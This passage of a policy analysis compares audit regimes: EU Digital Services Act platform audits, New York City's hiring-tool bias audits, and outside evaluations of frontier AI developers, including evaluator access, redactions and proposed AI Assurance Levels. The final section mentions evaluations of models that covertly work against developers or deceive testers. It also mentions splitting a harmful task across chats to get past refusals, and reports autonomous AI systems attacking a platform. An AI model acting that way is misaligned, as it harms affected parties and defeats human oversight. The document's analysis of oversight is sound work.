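KPMG has published the most complete counts. It is an interested party, because it audits TikTok and belongs to the industry group whose advice produced many of the gaps. The figures for overall opinions in 2024 are calculated from its percentages:

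| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services in the study | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

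Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion. The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX should have had their first audits in 2025 but had not published reports by December.

The count of missing opinions for 2024 is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same study KPMG lists AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram as services without a normal overall opinion. It describes their result as an overall "(Negative) Disclaimer of Opinion" or no opinion at all, and adds that the audit firm may decide which to use, so BDO's hybrid label had a precedent.

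More than four-fifths of services were graded negative in both years, so the overall opinion carries little information. It does not distinguish X, which had no negative conclusions in 2025, from Wikipedia, which had the highest share of them. Readers have to look at the individual obligations to see that difference.

KPMG describes the change at that level as a "steady improvement". Negative conclusions fell by almost half, but the percentages for single obligations add up to 100% with no share for missing conclusions, so they seem to leave out whatever the auditors did not assess, as Meta's 90% did. The omission matters because, in 2025, auditors could not reach a conclusion on the main duty to assess systemic risks for 18% of services, or on the duty to reduce those risks for 17%.

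Some of the improvement also comes from X's switch from FTI to BDO as its auditor. FTI had given X many negative conclusions, and BDO gave it none. X may have fixed some of the problems between the audits, but any negative conclusions on provisions that BDO skipped also disappeared from the statistics.

Auditors also withheld conclusions for reasons other than investigations. Nine of the 19 services in the first round had several disclaimers each. Zalando's auditor issued disclaimers for provisions it could not test, such as the one on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, because the Commission had not yet published a list of those bodies. Other auditors responded to the missing list by declaring such provisions out of scope, or by giving a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as well as it could. Because of these differences, a ranking of platforms by their share of positive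 conclusions would partly reflect their auditors' practices.

### What the Commission found in the gaps

The Commission has since reached preliminary findings on several subjects that EY did not assess. In October 2025 it found that Facebook and Instagram did not make it easy for users to flag illegal content, and that Meta did not give researchers easy access to data, according to Manila Bulletin's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* (2025).

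On 3 December 2026, the European Commission turned to systemic risks. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU. It also said that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest both sets of findings.

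The findings match the gaps because the same investigations produced both. The findings do not prove that EY would have found the problems. But the Commission opened this case in April 2024, so the public waited more than two and a half years for an official view on a duty that an auditor was supposed to assess every year. Appeals could add years. If auditors follow the industry group's advice, every new investigation will also remove something from the next audit. By KPMG's count, the Commission had started 15 investigations by the beginning of 2026.

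The Commission could tell auditors whether an open investigation is an acceptable reason to withhold a conclusion. As of December 2025 it had not formally addressed the question, according to Albert. It could also add a fourth label, "no conclusion", to the delegated regulation, so auditors would no longer have to choose between calling a gap a failure and leaving the service without a grade.

The third round of reports was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify all its users' ages, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument. Unlike X, Pornhub had kept the auditor that gave it a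 bad result, but the audit cannot force it to change its policy.

These rules will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, so around December 2026, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. Under the delegated regulation, which already mentions applications built on large language models, auditors are to examine the provider's controls first and choose their tests based on how strong those controls are. If ChatGPT's auditor copies EY's clause and gives no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithms, the audit will exclude most of the product.

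## New York City's hiring-tool bias audits: a fixed calculation with the name of an audit

Auditors under the Digital Services Act must reach a conclusion on each obligation, though they sometimes withhold one. By contrast, under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor of hiring software must calculate a set of ratios but does not have to conclude anything from them, even though the city calls the work a "bias audit".

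### The impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, such as a program that reads résumés and recommends whom to interview. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Enforcement began in July 2023.

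The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 40 of the women and 50 of the men. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.50, so the impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 for women and 1 for men.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other threshold. The law allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 to publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

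The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and rate.

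### How close this is to agreed-upon procedures

New York City's bias audits mostly resemble agreed-upon procedures in accounting. The steps are set in advance, the results are numbers, and readers have to decide what the numbers mean.

| | Agreed-upon procedures (ISRS 4400) | Local Law 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the checks | The client and the accountant | The city sets a minimum |
| Conclusion on the whole subject | Prohibited | Optional |
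| Independence | Only if another rule requires it | Required |
| Statement that the work gives no assurance | Required | Not required |

New York does better on the first row, because an employer cannot ask its auditor to leave out race. Its independence rule is also stricter than the one for accountants. Nobody who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, may audit the tool.

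The accountants do better in the other two rows. New York neither requires nor prohibits a conclusion, so an auditor can do the minimum and then announce that the tool "passed". The city has no list of approved auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

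### The city's example, rewritten

The city's rules contain a worked example of a bias audit. An employer wants to use a résumé-screening tool and asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The example is invented, but it was the model for the real summaries. If the auditor did only the minimum, an agreed-upon procedures report on the same figures could look like this, with the less striking results left out for brevity:

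> **Agreed-upon procedures report on selection rates for a résumé-screening tool**
>
> **Purpose.** The vendor engaged us to calculate the figures that New York City requires before an employer may use the tool. The vendor acknowledges that the procedures are appropriate for this purpose. We make no representation about that. This report may not be suitable for any other purpose.
>
> **Data.** The vendor gave us applicant records that it had collected from several employers. We did not compare them with the employers' own files.
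>
> **Procedures and findings**
>
> 1. *We calculated the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex.* The tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (ratio 1.00) and 555 of 1,181 women (0.98).
> 2. *We did the same for each race or ethnicity.* The highest rate was for White applicants, 412 of 797 (1.00). The lowest was for Black applicants, 170 of 390 (0.84).
> 3. *We did the same for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.* Thirteen ratios were above 0.80. For Native American or Alaska Native women, the tool selected 7 of 17 (0.79).
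> 4. *We counted the applicants whose sex or race is unknown.* There were 250. Procedures 1 to 3 exclude them.
> 5. *We compared the totals in procedures 2 and 3.* They agree for six of the seven racial or ethnic categories. For Hispanic applicants, procedure 2 gives 204 selected out of 408, and procedure 3 gives 172 out of 395.
>
> **No assurance.** This is not an assurance engagement. We give no opinion or conclusion on whether the tool is valid, lawful or fair. If we had performed additional procedures, we might have found other matters to report.

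The original already gives the source of the data and the number of unknown applicants. The rewrite adds that the vendor commissioned the work, that nobody checked the vendor's records, and that the auditor has no view on whether the tool is fair.

Procedure 5 is also new. The city does not require it, so an accountant could include it only if the client agreed, but it reveals an error in the city's own tables. One table has 13 more Hispanic applicants than the other, and 32 more of them selected. A few applicants of unknown sex might explain the extra applicants, but 13 more applicants can add at most 13 selections. With the second set of figures, the ratio for Hispanic applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84.

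The third finding deserves some caution because the group has only 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. The group also makes up less than 2% of the data, so the auditor could have left out its ratio, the only one below 0.80 in the example.

The rewritten report makes it harder to pass the calculation off as a certificate of fairness, but a job applicant would still struggle to use it because it does not explain whether 0.84 is worrying.

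### What a correct calculation can hide

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every bias audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They published their data and code so that others could check the results. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination in hiring.

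Auditors did not even apply the formula consistently. Dividing by the highest rate cannot give a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained one, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some reports, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Results that vary depending on who calculates them would not qualify as findings under ISRS 4400.

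The choice of data matters more, because an auditor can pool records from many employers, and pooling can hide disparities. Suppose one employer's tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, while another's advances 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women advanced, so the ratio is 1.00. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's example because it seems to merge all the data, which blurs the differences between positions and even between employers.

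Using the median causes a similar problem for tools that give scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1.00. But if an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, they might be 16 men and 4 women, a ratio of 0.25. The published figure would be correct but wouldn't help applicants judge their chances.

People whose sex or race was unknown appeared in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much these people could change the ratios by assuming that they all belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. Under that assumption, the ratio for Black applicants in the city's example could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, and 70% of the ratios they tested could have been below 0.80. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead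 spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.80 fell to 28%.

A gap this large could force a financial auditor to disclaim an opinion. A New York bias auditor only has to report the number.

If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, a method that could reveal almost nothing about the tool.

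Some vendors and auditors made strong claims from weak evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is audit-washing, and a rule like ISRS 4400's would have prohibited it.

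### Few employers publish

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

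The study can't show how many of the 95% of employers for which it found no audit broke the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it and decided that the law did not apply, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same product and only one would need an audit. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. When they wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

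Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published results may be better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.80, but some auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would not meet that threshold. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The paper, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

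Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems, because a full audit like the city's example has 23 ratios, and only one has to be below 0.80 for the audit to be counted in the 53%.

Lawyers may have advised clients not to publish, since a low ratio could help someone who sues for discrimination. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, a presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but New York State has since written such claims into its own law. Employers in the city therefore still have a reason not to publish a low ratio. Fines for breaking Local Law 144 are at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate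 violation. For a large company, these fines are small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit.

### The city looked and found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Its commissioner told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to address this, and had not had many complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

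One reason for the silence emerged that December, when the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

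The Comptroller also repeated one of the department's own checks. The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations. The 32 companies were probably not the worst offenders, since they had all published audits.

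Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.) The department promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether companies renew their audits every year. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints are so rare, or to investigate the 17 potential violations fully. These refusals leave the main weakness in place, because enforcement still depends on complaints and an applicant rejected by software usually cannot know that an audit is missing.

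As of August 2026, enforcement had not yet tightened, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that it could do so quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. Other states have been slow to copy the audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits, although courts may take anti-bias testing into account. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and also requires notice, but it postponed its detailed rules in June.

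### What accountants offer for AI systems

Accountants have little presence in this market. The most common auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' collection were Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, none of which is an accounting firm. But the accounting profession already has standards that would fit these audits.

In the United States, the AICPA's attestation standards let an accountant give reasonable or limited assurance on almost any subject that has suitable criteria. For example, a vendor could state that it tests its hiring tool for unequal outcomes before every release and that a named executive approves the results. An accountant could then examine whether that statement is true.

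In 2023, Germany's institute of auditors, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), issued IDW PS 861, a standard for auditing AI systems. These audits are voluntary and separate from the audit of a company's accounts. The standard builds on ISAE 3000, which most auditors used under the Digital Services Act. The company describes its system and the measures it takes to meet a set of criteria, which cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, security and performance. The accountant then gives an opinion on whether the measures are suitably designed and in place. In a fuller engagement, the opinion also covers whether they worked over a period.

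An engagement of this kind could find that a company has good controls over bias without publishing any impact ratios. New York's calculation provides the ratio but doesn't show who would act on a bad one.

Agreed-upon procedures would also suit calculating selection rates. Published agreed-upon procedures reports on AI are hard to find, but that may only be because clients keep them private.

### The case for an opinion against set criteria

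Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, want AI auditors to give opinions as financial auditors do. In their "criterion audit", the auditor judges a system against public criteria and publishes whether the system met each one, along with the level of assurance and an overall opinion. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has used the framework for New York bias audits since 2022, so they have both experience of the work and a commercial interest in the framework.

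For Local Law 144 they wrote 14 main criteria. Eight are about the calculation and require the company to define the tool, describe the data and justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer. Three require someone in the company to be accountable for the risk of unequal outcomes and to have done that job. The last three require an assessment of the tool's risks.

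The company does the testing and submits its evidence. The auditor then checks whether the evidence is genuine, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation. Lam and colleagues prefer this to auditors running the tests themselves, because those auditors would then be judging their own work, which people do poorly. But the auditor sees mostly what the company chose to test, much as Price Waterhouse saw the documents McKesson & Robbins chose to show it.

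They give an example of how the parts of the audit help each other. A risk assessment might reveal that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who knows this can ask whether the impact ratio reflects who appears on that page, a question the law does not require anyone to ask.

This is more useful than a bare table to a reader who cannot judge the method. It would also bring in the accountants' rule on scope limitations, if auditors followed it, so a vendor that withheld data could receive a disclaimer of opinion. Lam and colleagues cite the disclaimer as an example of the clearly defined outcomes that AI auditing lacks.

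However, none of the 14 criteria sets a minimum impact ratio. They require the company to disclose its ratios and have a sensible process for handling them, so a tool that advances women at half the rate of men could meet them all. The opinion would be accurate, since Local Law 144 allows such a tool, but applicants who read that it had passed a bias audit would reasonably assume that outcomes were equal. The auditor should state next to the opinion that passing does not mean this.

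Lam and colleagues also acknowledge the problem of opinion shopping. Little prevents an auditor from making its audit easy to pass to win clients, and a firm that sets itself stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Assurance makes this problem worse in one respect, because it lets a lenient auditor sell a favourable opinion. Even a lenient auditor that only calculates ratios still has to publish them.

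### Would an honest label end the checks?

If the city required the words "this is not an assurance engagement" on every bare calculation, some employers and vendors might stop paying for the calculations. That worry is reasonable, since Binance's customers lost an outside check when Mazars withdrew. Despite their faults, the New York audits have been useful, because researchers needed the published results to find the low ratios and the missing data.

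But most of these employers commission a bias audit because the law requires one, and a new label would not change that. A few more might decide that their software is out of scope, which they can already do with little risk. A new label is more likely to deter vendors. The law does not require them to publish audits, but five of the 19 reports that Wright and colleagues found in the law's first month came from vendors, who were probably attracted in part by the word "audit".

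Nobody has tested how many would stop. The city could limit the loss by keeping the required calculation, calling it an impact-ratio report, and reserving "audit" for work that ends in an opinion. A vendor that wanted to advertise an audit would then have to let someone examine enough to give an opinion.

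## Evaluations and audits of frontier AI developers: importing the two rules

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. After it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people thought it was the companies' auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, published on 30 May 2024, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation.

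Binance called a set of findings an audit, and its accountants took nine days to distance themselves. METR itself corrected the description of its work, although no professional rule required it to. Outside evaluators have since gained much more access to "frontier" developers, the companies whose models are at or near the state of the art. They have also begun to report publicly which information the companies withheld from them or did not let them publish.

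### What outside evaluators can see

In February and March 2026, METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

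METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and let it use their models for free. METR therefore doesn't depend on a client for fees, as an accountant does, but it still needs the company's permission to get access.

Evaluators wanted earlier access because many outside tests had covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used a dangerous model internally for months. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

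In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

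OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Their terms differ a good deal, judging by the assessors' own announcements and the passages from OpenAI quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
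| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | The first phase covers that run only, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

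Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Helping a client debug its training is useful, but an accountant who had helped a client in this way would not be independent enough to give an opinion on the result.

Critics thought the arrangements fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

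Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said publicly that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. An accountant who thought the same about an audit would have to consider whether to accept the job. Apollo accepted a pilot and said what was wrong with it, which is defensible as long as nobody later presents the pilot as the full evaluation.

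### Redacted evidence and missing evidence

An evaluator can still form a conclusion when evidence it has seen is redacted from the report, but it may be unable to when the company refused to provide the evidence. A reader may not be able to tell a redaction from a refusal, because the evidence is missing from the report in both cases.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an example of redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

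METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

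This would not be a scope limitation in accounting, because METR saw the evidence. Financial auditors also publish very little of what they examine, but their readers can rely on a known standard, independence rules and a regulator that inspects the auditor's files. METR's readers have much less of this to rely on, so the evidence itself, most of which they did not see, matters more to them.

The redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

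Some of OpenAI's restrictions go further than redaction. For example, Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. If that model deceived its testers and the released ones did not, Transluce's public report could be accurate and still mislead readers. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The accountants' procedure includes telling the board, but this does not replace the public report.

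The other is the rule on what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a month, and no document confirms it. If OpenAI also declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. A financial auditor would not normally publish the conversation either, but one who believed the engineer would have to consider the information when forming an opinion. Apollo should likewise consider it when deciding how confidently to state its conclusions.

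### A partial version of the rule on refusals

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that come close to the accountants' rule on scope limitations. The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board committee, or directly to the committee.

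The steps come in much the same order as in ISA 705. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. If several evaluators use the same standard, readers can compare the access each one had. That would be an improvement because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* found, evaluations usually take place under confidential contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

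These terms lack ISA 705's last step, the duty to qualify or disclaim an opinion, or withdraw, once the missing evidence is serious enough. Transluce has promised to explain the effect of a refusal, but its announcement sets no point at which it must withhold a conclusion. A careful evaluator may withhold one anyway, but another could list ten refusals in an appendix and still write "we found no serious problems" in its summary.

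METR has shown how an evaluator can report weak evidence without a formal rule for doing so. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey of model use behind this claim had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

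But METR had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but added that Anthropic's report had not established this. An accountant would recognise this use of other evidence as alternative procedures. METR told readers more than a clean audit opinion would, because such an opinion has no place for criticism of the company's evidence. Auditors normally report weak records to the board, not to the public.

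### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors proposed a more systematic approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous checking of its safety and security claims and practices by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect to do some of these audits.

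They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a small number of months | Several versions of a particular system, with the option of switching off its safety filters; a limited set of internal documents; the company's written statements about training | Yes |
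| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months | Partial access to the inner workings of one or more systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; staff across several departments | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet |

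They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, although METR had declined the title of auditor in 2024. METR's stay at Anthropic in autumn 2026 resembled AAL-2 in its length and access to staff and records, but it covered one question rather than the company's safety as a whole.

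The levels would make some refusals easy to interpret. If a company orders an AAL-2 audit and then withholds its training logs, it has broken the terms of that level. The auditor could not honestly issue an AAL-2 report, and should not relabel the work AAL-1 without saying so, for the same reason that an accountant may not turn an audit into a review because they could not get enough evidence.

A company can also avoid the problem by ordering AAL-1 from the start. Access at that level does not usually include training logs, so refusing them would not count as a scope limitation. That is fair if readers understand what AAL-1 leaves out, but experience with pension audits suggests that people stop noticing a standing exclusion.

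### Two meanings of "limited assurance"

The proposal borrows "limited assurance" from accounting, and cites the accountants' levels as a precedent, but it uses the phrase differently.

In accounting, the level of assurance describes how sure the practitioner is of a conclusion, and the scope of that conclusion is chosen separately. An accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single cash balance, or limited assurance on the accounts of a multinational. The AALs combine certainty and scope, because an AAL-1 audit provides less certainty than an AAL-3 audit and covers less of the company. A reader who sees "limited assurance" on a developer's website could take it to mean moderate confidence in the whole company, when the audit may have covered one system.

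Even the best frontier AI audit now available also offers less assurance about deception than an ordinary financial audit. An audit that gives reasonable assurance on financial statements aims to find material misstatements caused by either error or fraud, though it often misses fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are less likely to detect deliberate deception, and leaves that task mainly to the two levels that are not yet feasible.

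AAL-1 describes access, time and methods. An AAL-1 auditor who noticed something suspicious in the last week of an audit would also need a rule on whether to extend the work or withhold the conclusion. Limited assurance in accounting already has such a rule.

The levels are still a reasonable idea, and a report could avoid most of the confusion by separately stating what the auditor examined, how sure the auditor is, and what access the auditor had. For example, it could say "Limited assurance on one claim about Model M, based on AAL-1 access", which is clumsier than "AAL-1 audited" but harder to misuse.

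### Taking a part for the whole

Brundage and his co-authors worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines part of a company's work correctly and then treats the result as if it applied to the whole company. They describe four ways this can happen.

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor tests the flagship product, while the company uses a riskier model internally or has made a version with weaker safeguards for a particular customer.
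- **Configuration drift.** The company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter after the test, so the results no longer describe what people are using.
- **Unsafe combinations.** A model refuses a harmful request in one chat but carries it out in pieces when software splits the task between several chats.
- **Mismatched security.** The public product is well protected, but a thief could steal the model from a poorly guarded training system and run it without any safeguards.

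The accountants' ban on piecemeal opinions deals with a smaller version of the same problem. The problem is smaller in accounting because the balance sheet is supposed to list everything the company owns. A developer has no equivalent list of its models, so an auditor who is shown three may not know that there are thirty.

The proposal therefore asks auditors to state what they assumed when they treated one part of the company as representative of the whole. Reports would follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Findings would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the company had replaced the model. This is stricter than the accountants' rules, under which a report carries a date but does not lapse.

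### Should a refusal count against the developer?

The proposal would also have auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without good reason, and it cites ISA 705 and the American standard AS 3105 in support. But when a company withholds evidence, both standards call for a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal, not a finding that the accounts are wrong.

The phrase comes from the courts, where a judge or jury may assume that a destroyed document would have hurt the case of the person who destroyed it. A court needs a default when the evidence is gone because it has to decide for one side or the other. An auditor does not have to decide and can say that it does not know.

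A refusal is still evidence of something. Suppose one developer in ten has training logs that reveal a serious problem. Of those developers, 60% refuse to show them. Of the others, 30% also refuse, to protect trade secrets. For every 100 developers, that makes 6 refusals from companies with a problem and 27 from companies without one. The chance that a refusing developer has a problem is therefore 6 ÷ 33, or about 18%. The refusal has nearly doubled the auditor's suspicion, yet more than four in five refusing developers have nothing serious in their logs. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

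The accounting standards allow this kind of suspicion, since a refusal may lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud. The two standards are a reasonable precedent for "adverse inference" if the term means only this, but they are a precedent against it if it means reporting that the developer's safeguards are inadequate.

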